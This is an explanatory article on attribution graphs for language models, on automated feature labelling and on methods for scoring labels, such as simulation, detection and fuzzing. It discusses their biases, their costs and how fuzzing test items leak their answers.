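# Noisy automated feature labels and the comparison of attribution graphs

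## Attribution graphs, feature labels and what counts as the same node

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, and its edges represent the estimated influence of one piece on another. Most current work follows a version of the method that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

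One of their prompts, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", has become the standard example. The model answers "Austin". It might get there by way of Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The graph contains evidence of both, with one route through features for Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. This reading depends on someone having decided that certain features are "for Texas".

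### Features and dictionaries

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position with a large set of artificial neurons. Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. This makes individual neurons poor units for a graph.

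Dictionary learning is the common way around this. A dictionary is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write it as two steps. From a vector of activations h, the dictionary computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h̃ = W_dec z + b_dec

where the W's and b's are learned parameters and f keeps the entries of z from going negative. The list z is often 32 or more times as long as h. Training pushes h̃ towards some target vector while keeping few entries of z above zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and its only built-in name is its place in the list, such as feature 5943 of layer 21. Nothing in the training attaches a meaning to that number.

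Dictionaries differ in what they are trained to output. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input activations, while a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input and so approximates the block's computation. In a per-layer transcoder, each feature serves one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

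The choice of dictionary changes the graph, so comparing paths across graphs is partly comparing dictionaries. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into first-layer features. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn. If the model works that way, the cross-layer graph omits part of the mechanism.

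### From a prompt to a graph

To build a graph, Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's MLP blocks with the transcoder's reconstructions. The resulting "replacement model" is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version matched the original's most likely next token on half of a varied set of prompts. So for each prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took in the original model on that prompt. The outputs then match the original's exactly, but the copy may still reach them by a different mechanism.

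Holding those parts still makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from one to the other. The weights of the edges into a feature sum to that feature's activity before its activation function applies. Besides features and error nodes, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens and for the likeliest next tokens.

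Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, which is why pruning comes next. The pruning algorithm takes the absolute edge weights, scales them so that the weights into each node sum to one, and adds up influence along paths of every length. With A now standing for the whole matrix of scaled weights, that sum is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

and nodes with little total influence on the output drop out. At the default settings the surviving nodes account for roughly 80% of the influence. The graph typically shrinks about tenfold in nodes and five-hundredfold in edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary; they picked them by hand to keep graphs readable without losing important paths. For one prompt, about an acronym, 236 nodes survive at a threshold of 0.95, 55 at the default of 0.8, and 27 at 0.7. A concept that is missing from a pruned graph may have played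 no part in the answer, or it may have fallen just below the line.

The remaining nodes still include many near-duplicates, which researchers group into supernodes. In one prompt involving an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. They could be grouped into one supernode because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. In the Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues made for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the supernode "Texas" contains six features from layers 4 to 20, all active on the token "Dallas". Other supernodes in the same graph are named "capital", "state" and "capital cities / say a capital city".

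In the simplified diagram for Haiku, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and both "Texas" and "say a capital" promote "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups first, then tested the diagram by suppressing one supernode at a time in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and "say Austin" but barely changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals.

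But researchers choose supernodes by judgement, one prompt at a time. Depending on the claim at hand, Ameisen and colleagues grouped features that fire in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges. They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. In a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, their Jordan supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. That grouping is reasonable for this prompt, but the same feature would belong in a different supernode on a prompt about corporate mergers.

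### How a label comes about

Dictionaries with millions of features are too large to label by hand, so language models write most labels. The basic method has changed little. Researchers run the model they are studying over a large body of text and record where each feature fires. They collect the passages where the feature fires most strongly, mark the tokens it fires on, and often add the output tokens it most promotes or suppresses. Then they give this to an explainer, which is also a language model, and ask for a short phrase describing the feature.

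Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this for Gemma-2-2B with five passages per feature and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the explainer. Their labels for features in the Dallas graph include "Texas (state)", "Dallas (city)", "say capital city" and "say 'governor'". Another label is "capital (economics)", for a feature that fires on the word "capital" in texts about loans and production. The feature is active on this prompt even though the prompt uses "capital" in a different sense.

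Labels also depend partly on the explainer's instructions. The explainer must keep the label itself to five words or fewer, and when the promoted tokens cluster on one city or state, it must name that place rather than a broader category. Different instructions could have produced "US state" instead of "Texas". The explainer also receives the graph's prompt, which it may use only for disambiguation, but a feature that appears in two graphs could still get a slightly different label in each.

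Labels that begin with "say" are harder to generate. A feature may fire on "in", "from" or "the" just before the name of a capital city, and an explainer given only those tokens will probably label it as a feature about prepositions. In June 2025, Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features and generate graphs, introduced a method that aims to catch such cases (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). The site's older method gave the explainer only the top activations. The new one adds the tokens that the feature promotes and a separate list of the tokens that come immediately after the point of strongest activation. If that second list has a pattern, the explainer's label is "say" plus the pattern.

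Lin's example is feature 14110 in layer 20. Under the older method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet described it as "citation numbers". The new label is "say 8", because every token after the feature's peak activation was an 8. The promoted tokens were unrelated to the number, so the pattern was visible only in the list of following tokens.

The new label for feature 5943 in layer 21 came from its promoted tokens. The older label was a mixture of locations, political words and code; the new one is "cities". The same feature also seems to appear in the Dallas graph of Hanna and colleagues, in the group labelled "capital cities / say a capital city". The layer and index match, although their text names a different dictionary for that graph. If so, the feature has had three descriptions, none of them absurd, and a program that compares phrases would treat them as three different features.

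Lin concedes that the new method may miss patterns that span longer passages, because it calls for very short answers and often works from bare lists of tokens, though Lin had not come across a clear case. Neuronpedia ran it on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma transcoders and made the results the default labels in graphs. Three of the six Texas features in the Dallas graph lie outside that range, in layers 4, 7 and 14, so a reader of such a graph may well see labels from two methods.

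People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels and generally found human ones more reliable. But when they studied addition, where they could check every feature against all the two-digit sums, they found they had mislabelled several from text examples alone. They had labelled one feature "sums ending in 5" because a 5 came next in the examples, when it was actually a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Most topics don't allow such a check. Scoring methods are meant to substitute for it by testing how well a label predicts where its feature fires.

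### Three ways to call two nodes the same

Suppose a researcher makes a second graph, for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Los Angeles is", and wants to know which parts of the Dallas graph reappear in it.

The strictest test is to match nodes by index. If both graphs come from the same model and the same dictionary, feature 5943 of layer 21 is the same unit in both, and no interpretation is needed. The features for the word "capital" may well match this way. But the test can miss a match that would be obvious to a person. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features that fired on some of the prompts, and features seemed narrower in larger dictionaries. The test can also match nodes that play unrelated roles in the two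 graphs, as could happen with a feature like the one for Jordan and "synergy".

A looser test matches features by their measured behaviour. Two features might count as the same if they respond to the same texts, promote the same tokens, or have the same effect when suppressed. Birardi and Paulo take a similar approach in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), building supernodes within a graph based on how features respond to probe prompts written by a language model. Matching by behaviour can pair features from different dictionaries, but it takes more computation, and someone has to choose the texts and set a threshold for similarity.

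Matching by label treats two nodes as the same if their labels are identical or if another language model classifies them as equivalent. Once the labels exist, this takes almost no additional work, and it works for any pair of graphs. However, every weakness in the labels also affects the matching. Two features that behave differently may both be labeled "cities", and a single concept may be labeled in several different ways.

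The most interesting comparison between the Dallas and Los Angeles graphs needs something like a label. The Dallas graph has features that fire on text about Texas, while the Los Angeles graph has features with different indices that fire on text about California. Yet the natural finding is that both graphs show the model computing the state first and then its capital. This finding relies on interpreting each group of features as the state containing the city in its own prompt.

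Lindsey and colleagues made this claim for Dallas and Oakland, whose graphs they call "analogous", and tested it by suppressing the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switching on the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, within layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the two groups of features play the same role in the computation, and it doesn't depend on how anyone words the labels. But the researchers knew which features to swap because they had read and named them, which is feasible for two prompts but will probably be left to a language model for a thousand.

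Features can be matched by index only when both graphs use the same dictionary. The circuit-tracer library that Hanna and colleagues released offers three dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, one per-layer and two cross-layer ones of different sizes, as well as others for the Llama and Qwen models. The same index in two of these dictionaries refers to unrelated features. A comparison between models therefore has to match features by behaviour or by label.

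### From single graphs to pooled claims

In their review *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it can't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Similarly, it can trace the steps from Dallas to Austin without explaining how the model stores facts in general. The reviewers note that general findings often come from studying what many related prompts share.

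Addition shows why pooling attribution graphs may not be enough to uncover a model's mechanism. Researchers have presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a kind of helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task contain no helix, only lookup-table features for particular combinations of inputs. The reviewers say that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structure. If they are right, a researcher who pools a thousand graphs from the same transcoder will get a better list of lookup features but may still not find the helix.

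The landscape review leaves open two questions that bear directly on pooling: how to merge graphs, or otherwise get a more global picture, and whether forming supernodes can be automated. Users had by then generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, but in November 2025 Hanna and colleagues still wrote that how to turn many circuits into one coherent mechanism for a task "is still unknown". Part of the difficulty, as in the "during" experiment, is that different members of a family of features are active on different prompts, so the same mechanism can look different from one prompt to the next.

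One alternative is to read the weights between features directly, since these don't change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found interference, where two features that are never active together still have a large weight between them that has no effect on what the model does. They could filter out much of it by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together, but they don't consider this a full solution, partly because it works poorly when one feature suppresses another. This approach also still requires someone to interpret the connected features.

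Researchers can today make pooled claims, which describe a set of graphs instead of a single one. The simplest kind is a count. Patel and colleagues, who also automated the grouping step, report that their procedure found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they examined. They offer two explanations for the other half: the dictionary may lack features for those words, or the model may not always plan. A count also needs a clear denominator, because a share of the graphs that someone managed to interpret is not a share of all the prompts tried. The Haiku study reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and that the published examples come from these successes.

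Other claims are about a difference between groups of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues give a small example, pairing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active on at least one of the two. Feature indices are enough for that comparison because it uses a single dictionary and closely matched prompts. But half of the prompts used by Patel and colleagues are about US states and half are about foreign countries. Testing whether the model takes the intermediate step more often for states would mean comparing nodes for Texas and Ohio with nodes for Germany and India. Those nodes are linked only by their labels, so the comparison is fair only if the explainer labels both groups equally well.

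The most ambitious claim is that the same path, from city to state to capital, recurs across prompts. This requires several nodes to match at once and the edges between them to survive pruning. Even finding the path in every graph doesn't show how much of the answer came through it, because other paths may also contribute. In Gemma's graph for Dallas, for example, there are direct connections from Dallas to Austin alongside the path through Texas.

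## Scoring a label by simulation, detection and fuzzing

A label such as "Texas (state)" implies that the feature fires on text about Texas and not on other text. To test this, researchers give the label to a scorer, a language model that can't see the feature's real activations, and ask it where the feature should fire in a set of texts. The score measures how well the scorer's answers agree with the recorded activations. The score also depends on the scorer and the choice of texts, so two scores for the same label can differ a lot.

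### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model, and then had GPT-4 "simulate" each neuron by predicting its activation on every token of a text from the label alone. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to dictionary features. Their version goes as follows:

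1. They take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a web-text collection, record the feature's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They pick the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, which writes the label.
3. They give the label to GPT-3.5 with five other highly activating fragments and five random ones, and ask for an activation for every token.
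4. They compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations over all 640 tokens.

The prediction for a token is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the scorer assigns to each. Cunningham and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 in the third step because OpenAI's public interface returned those probabilities for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

The correlation is Pearson's:

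r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

where aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The sums run over the tokens of all fragments pooled together. A fragment on which the feature never fires has no correlation of its own, since its real activations don't vary, but in the pool it still counts against a label that led the scorer to predict activity there.

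A feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't" can show how the formula treats a label that is too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses this feature as an example in a July 2024 write-up of its scoring work. The activations below are invented, and each row averages 1.

| | Please | don't | stop | now | , | the | bus | stop | is | closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
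| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the broad label, the numerator is 30 and the two sums of squares are 58 and 40, so r = 30/√2320, or about 0.62. For the narrow label, r = 70/√5220, or about 0.97. The bus stop lowers the broad label's score by a third.

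If the text says "bus lane" instead of "bus stop", the broad label no longer causes a false alarm, and its score rises to 0.97 too. The scorer predicted a 5 where the real value was 8, but correlation ignores overall scale and measures only whether the pattern of stronger and weaker activations matches. The test exposes the broad label only if the sampled text contains a "stop" on which the feature doesn't fire. Texts chosen because the feature fires on them will rarely contain one, which is why EleutherAI considers simulation biased towards recall, meaning it mostly checks whether a label covers the cases where the feature fires.

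Cunningham and colleagues score each label on five highly activating fragments and five "random" ones, but even the random fragments must show some variation in activation, so the feature fires somewhere in all ten. They include the highly activating fragments because a random 640 tokens would contain no strong activation for most features. They would prefer random fragments if the sample were large enough. When they scored on random fragments alone, the scores were significantly lower, so a simulation score means little unless the reader knows what mix of fragments produced it. They also skip any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the rarest features get no score.

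An uninformative label should score about 0, and a misleading one can score below that. Among the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, a label about words beginning with "w" scores 0.55, one about legal terms scores 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scores −0.11. Labels for individual neurons generally score lower. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the OpenAI work, give an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8.

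Correlation was partly a way to save money. Bills and colleagues also devised an "ablation score", which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones inside the model and measures how much the model's output changes. In the notation of Atkinson and Feucht, slightly simplified, it is

1 − E[JSD(output with predicted activations, real output)] / E[JSD(output with average activation, real output)]

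where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is 1 if the replacement changes nothing and 0 if the predictions do no better than a constant. This comes closer to what a reader of attribution graphs wants, because it weights mistakes by their effect on the output. But it is expensive to compute, and the OpenAI team mostly used correlation after finding it a reasonable stand-in.

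### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier of whether a feature is active. They reason that a dictionary feature is inactive nearly everywhere, so most of its variation is between off and on, and a label that predicts this correctly captures most of that variation. Getting a yes-or-no answer also takes less compute than predicting a number for every token. They released their code as a library called Delphi, which *Automating interpretability with agents* describes as the current standard for labelling sparse autoencoder features.

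For detection, the scorer sees the label and five short texts in random order, some of which activate the feature. It returns a 1 or a 0 for each. In the main experiments, each feature gets 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 texts that don't activate it. Each text is 32 tokens long. The prompt includes a few solved examples, which are rather loose. In one, the label is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", and the answer key has a 1 for a text about tackles and guards but a 0 for one about a defensive end.

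Fuzzing marks some of the tokens in each text, and the scorer decides whether the marks are in the right place. In EleutherAI's 2024 version, every text activates the feature. For each tenth of the activation range, five texts have marks on the tokens where the feature fires, and two have marks on randomly chosen tokens where it doesn't, for a total of 50 correctly marked texts and 20 wrongly marked ones.

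For its fuzzing score, Neuronpedia instead makes wrong examples from texts that don't activate the feature, highlighting random tokens in the same proportion. A scorer can then often succeed by recognising what a text is about, even if the label doesn't identify the right tokens. With the stricter version, EleutherAI found that its scorer almost completely failed to recognise misplaced marks, and suspected that the task was too hard for the model. A fuzzing score therefore needs a note on how the wrong examples were made. In either version, a scorer may get some answers right without using the label.

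Because its tests had 50 positive cases and only 20 negative ones, EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of positive cases that the scorer accepts, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it rejects. The table shows three hypothetical scorers on a detection test of this size.

| | Accepts, of 50 activating texts | Accepts, of 20 silent texts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
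|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 50 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Has a broad label | 45 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Has a narrow label | 30 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Plain accuracy gives the narrow label the same score as a scorer that never reads the texts. Balanced accuracy fixes that, but it doesn't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. The balanced accuracies in the last two rows differ by only 0.05, although one label covers too much and the other misses two-fifths of the feature's activity. Using the scores to correct a count requires separate values for sensitivity and specificity. With 100 texts of each kind, plain and balanced accuracy are equal.

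Chance is 0.5 for both detection and fuzzing, and Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.51 when they gave the scorer random labels. With real labels on a large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, using the open model Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, the median was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. With a typical label, then, the scorer is wrong on about one text in four. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.63 on detection.

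The cost estimates below, also from Paulo and colleagues, are for 100 texts per feature. Prices have changed since, but the cost ratios mostly depend on how many tokens each method needs.

| Score | The scorer answers | Chance | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes or no for each text | 0.5 | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
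| Fuzzing | Yes or no for each marked text | 0.5 | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one prompt | A strength for each token | 0 | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one prompt per token | A strength for each token | 0 | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for the prompt tokens, which providers of the leading closed models don't return. A researcher who wants to use one of those models as the scorer has to pay for the more expensive form, shown in the last row of the table.

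### Where the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues computed all the scores for the same 800 labels. The rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. This pattern makes sense given what each score measures. A label scores well on detection if it picks out the right texts, even if it points to the wrong word in them. The strict form of fuzzing depends on identifying the right tokens within a text. Simulation does too, and it is the only one of these scores that accounts for how strongly the feature fires.

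One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B has a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Its label describes verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. The feature fires on "is" in sentences like "this is technically correct syntax". In fuzzing, the "is" is marked, so the scorer can identify it as a linking verb and answer correctly. In detection, nothing is marked, and the label doesn't help because linking verbs are common and the label is vague about which contexts count.

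Another feature in the same layer, labeled as web addresses that contain query parameters, has a fuzzing score of 0.97 and a simulation score of 0.19. In the fuzzing test, the scorer only has to tell marked links from marked words that have nothing to do with links, which is easy. In simulation, it has to work out which pieces of the address the feature fires on, and the label doesn't contain that information. The label is probably good enough to support a claim that many graphs contain a feature for web addresses, but it wouldn't support a claim about which part of the address the model uses.

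To see which score best matches human judgement, the team had people rate how well 81 labels fitted particular texts, on a four-point scale. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with their ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Two other scores from the paper did much worse. The embedding score, which compares the label with each text by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), reached 0.32. The other, which checks whether the label makes activating texts more predictable to a language model, reached 0.34. The embedding score costs only about $50 per 100,000 features, though, and may be useful for weeding out the worst labels. The ranking deserves some caution because the raters judged how well a label fitted a given text, not how often it would also fit texts that don't activate the feature.

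### Which activating texts to use

Explainers often see only a feature's strongest activations, and a test that uses only those will score the resulting labels too highly. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes this criticism of neuron label evaluations in general. It argues that checking a label against the top activations measures recall but ignores weaker activations and precision, the share of inputs matching the label that activate the neuron. The paper recommends using correlation across the whole range of activations.

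Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the top activations with labels written from a random sample of all activations. Labels from the top activations were more concise and had higher specificity but lower sensitivity, and their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened. For one feature, the top activations led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range added cushions, zones, "buff" and the television character Buffy to the label, which raised its detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. But for another feature, the wider sample led the explainer to write a vague label about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54 on detection, while the label from the top activations, about food and leftovers, scored 0.89.

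This matters particularly for attribution graphs, because a feature can appear in a graph at any activation strength. A feature that is only weakly active on the prompt may be in the part of its range where its label fits worst, and a score averaged over the whole range won't show that.

### Random negatives and near misses

The choice of silent texts can change a score even more. Most tests draw them at random, and a random text usually has nothing in common with the texts that activate the feature. Suppose a test for the "stop" feature has 100 silent texts and only one contains "stop". The label "the word 'stop'" has a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.99, for a balanced accuracy of 0.995. If all the silent texts instead contain "stop", as in "bus stop", "full stop" or "stop it", specificity drops to 0 and balanced accuracy to 0.50, even though the label and the feature are the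 same.

Suppose 60% of the feature's activations follow "don't" and the rest follow "won't". The narrower label, "'stop' after 'don't'", then has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 1.00 in both tests, so it scores 0.80 in each. The broad label scores higher than this with random negatives but lower with near misses. A researcher who uses random negatives to choose between explainers will therefore tend to end up with broad labels.

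Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives can't show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a particular context, since that token is unlikely to appear in the random texts. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. One remedy is to take negatives from texts that activate a neighbouring feature, one with a similar direction in the dictionary. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 but put the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for features that fire together. Delphi's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, describes another option, searching for texts that are close in meaning to the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

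EleutherAI also tested precision by asking a language model to write ten texts that fit a label and then checking whether they activated the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 labels on a GPT-2 dictionary, the texts didn't activate the feature, either because the label left out necessary context or because the model wrote poor examples. This test can also miss an imprecise label. If a feature fires only on "don't stop" but is labeled "the word 'stop'", the model might write only sentences with "don't stop", which would make the label look precise.

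No single set of negatives gives the correct score, and a label that fails against very close near misses can still be adequate for its purpose. For comparing graphs, the sensible negatives are the cases that the comparison has to distinguish. If the claim is that Gemma represents Texas on the way to "Austin", the label "Texas" should be tested on texts about Oklahoma and California. Any label that mentions American states would almost certainly score highly against random web pages.

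### From a balanced test to ordinary text

Even with well-chosen negatives, a test with as many activating texts as silent ones is a poor picture of ordinary text, where a given feature is almost always silent. Suppose that a label has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.84, which would be a good result by the standards of Paulo and colleagues, and that its feature is active on 1% of texts. In a collection of 10,000 texts:

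- the feature is active on 100, and the scorer accepts 84 of them;
- the feature is silent on 9,900, and the scorer accepts 16% of them, or 1,584.

The scorer accepts 1,668 texts in total, and the feature is active on 84 of those, which is about 5%. In general, with p for the share of texts on which the feature is active,

precision = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

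At p = 0.1%, precision falls to about 0.5%. That may be the more realistic figure, because Paulo and colleagues say that most of their features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. For even half of the accepted texts to be real cases at p = 1%, specificity would have to be above 99%. A test with 100 silent texts can't establish that. Even if the scorer makes no false alarms on them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, and precision as low as 22%.

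Scorer errors will cause some of these false alarms. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers give lower scores, and a better scorer with the same label might well reject more of the silent texts. But a broad label will produce false alarms however good the scorer is, because the silent texts fit it.

How much low precision matters depends on how the label is used. For someone reading a graph who wants to know whether an active feature's label describes the prompt, sensitivity is more relevant, because it measures how often the label fits when the feature fires. But someone who concludes that the model didn't represent Texas because the graph has no feature labelled "Texas" is relying on precision. If the feature fires on only 5% of the texts that seem to fit its label, its absence from one graph is very weak evidence. Another feature may have served the same function, as with the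 "during" prompts.

### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

All the scores discussed so far, apart from the ablation score, are based on where a feature fires. This works better for a feature like "Texas (state)" than for one like "say capital city", whose label describes what the model is about to produce. To score such a label by detection, the scorer has to guess from the text whether the model being studied was about to name a capital city. EleutherAI found this problem with a feature in Pythia, a small open model. The feature fires on a mix of function words and punctuation but promotes "she", "her" and similar words. Its accurate label is that it promotes gendered pronouns, which a scorer can apply only by predicting where Pythia would promote one.

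Paulo and colleagues propose an intervention score for these features. They let the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once while they intervene on the feature. Then they ask how much more probable the label seems to a scorer after reading the altered text:

S = E[log p(label | text with the intervention) − log p(label | text without it)]

where E is the average over prompts and generated texts. A strong enough intervention can force a model to repeat one word, which would be trivially easy to label, so they compare scores only between interventions that shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount on average.

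They tried this on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, with labels written from the features' effects. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, and many features with poor fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe. One such feature promotes words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. A researcher who drops every feature below some detection threshold would therefore lose a disproportionate number of features like this one, which are often the closest to the answer in an attribution graph.

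### What a score leaves out about a graph

A label can score high on simulation, detection and fuzzing and still be wrong for a particular graph. The label "capital (economics)" from Gemma's Dallas graph doesn't fit the word "capital" in the Dallas prompt, but it might score very well because most of the test texts would be about money. One prompt like this among 100 activating texts would change the sensitivity by at most 0.01.

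The scores also don't use a graph's edges. Two features can have the same label and equally good scores while one feeds into "say Austin" and the other contributes almost nothing to the answer. The intervention score measures effects, but it averages them over many prompts. A feature's influence on one answer depends on what else is active. To find out what a feature does on the Dallas prompt, a researcher has to look at its edges in that graph and then suppress it on that prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their supernodes.

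## Checking that a score depends on the label

A good score is evidence for a label only if a wrong label would have scored worse on the same test. The scorer reads the label before it answers, but it also reads the test items, and sometimes it can answer correctly from those alone.

### Clues in the test items

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features from a dictionary on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Nearly all of the scorers were Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Chen compared them with a rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is among those marked for the scorer to judge, without using the label or the words of the text. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

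The rule works because of how Neuronpedia builds the items. A feature typically has 20 activating texts and five silent ones. Each activating text is a 17-token window around the token where the feature fires most strongly, and in 91.3% of them this peak is the ninth token, the middle one. The program marks every token with at least 0.3 times the text's maximum activation, which always includes the peak. A silent text has no peak, so the program marks random positions. But it resets its random-number generator to the same seed for each text, so it marks the same positions repeatedly, and these almost never include the ninth.

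The number of marks is another clue. In each silent text, the program marks as many tokens as the activating texts have active tokens on average, rounded up. In the activating texts, it marks only the more strongly active tokens, so these texts average 1.9 marks, against 3.6 in the silent texts. A rule that answers yes whenever the number of marks differs from the number in the silent texts scores 0.969.

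Chen calls such rules explanation-free, because they depend only on how the item was put together. There is a simple ceiling on what they can score. Let P₊ be the distribution of marks in activating texts and P₋ the distribution in silent ones. Any rule that reads only the marks then satisfies

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ · [1 + TV(P₊, P₋)]

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If silent texts always had four marks and activating texts never did, TV would be 1 and a rule could score perfectly. If the marks followed the same distribution in both, TV would be 0 and every such rule would score exactly 0.5. One could arrange this by giving each silent text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build a test with it.

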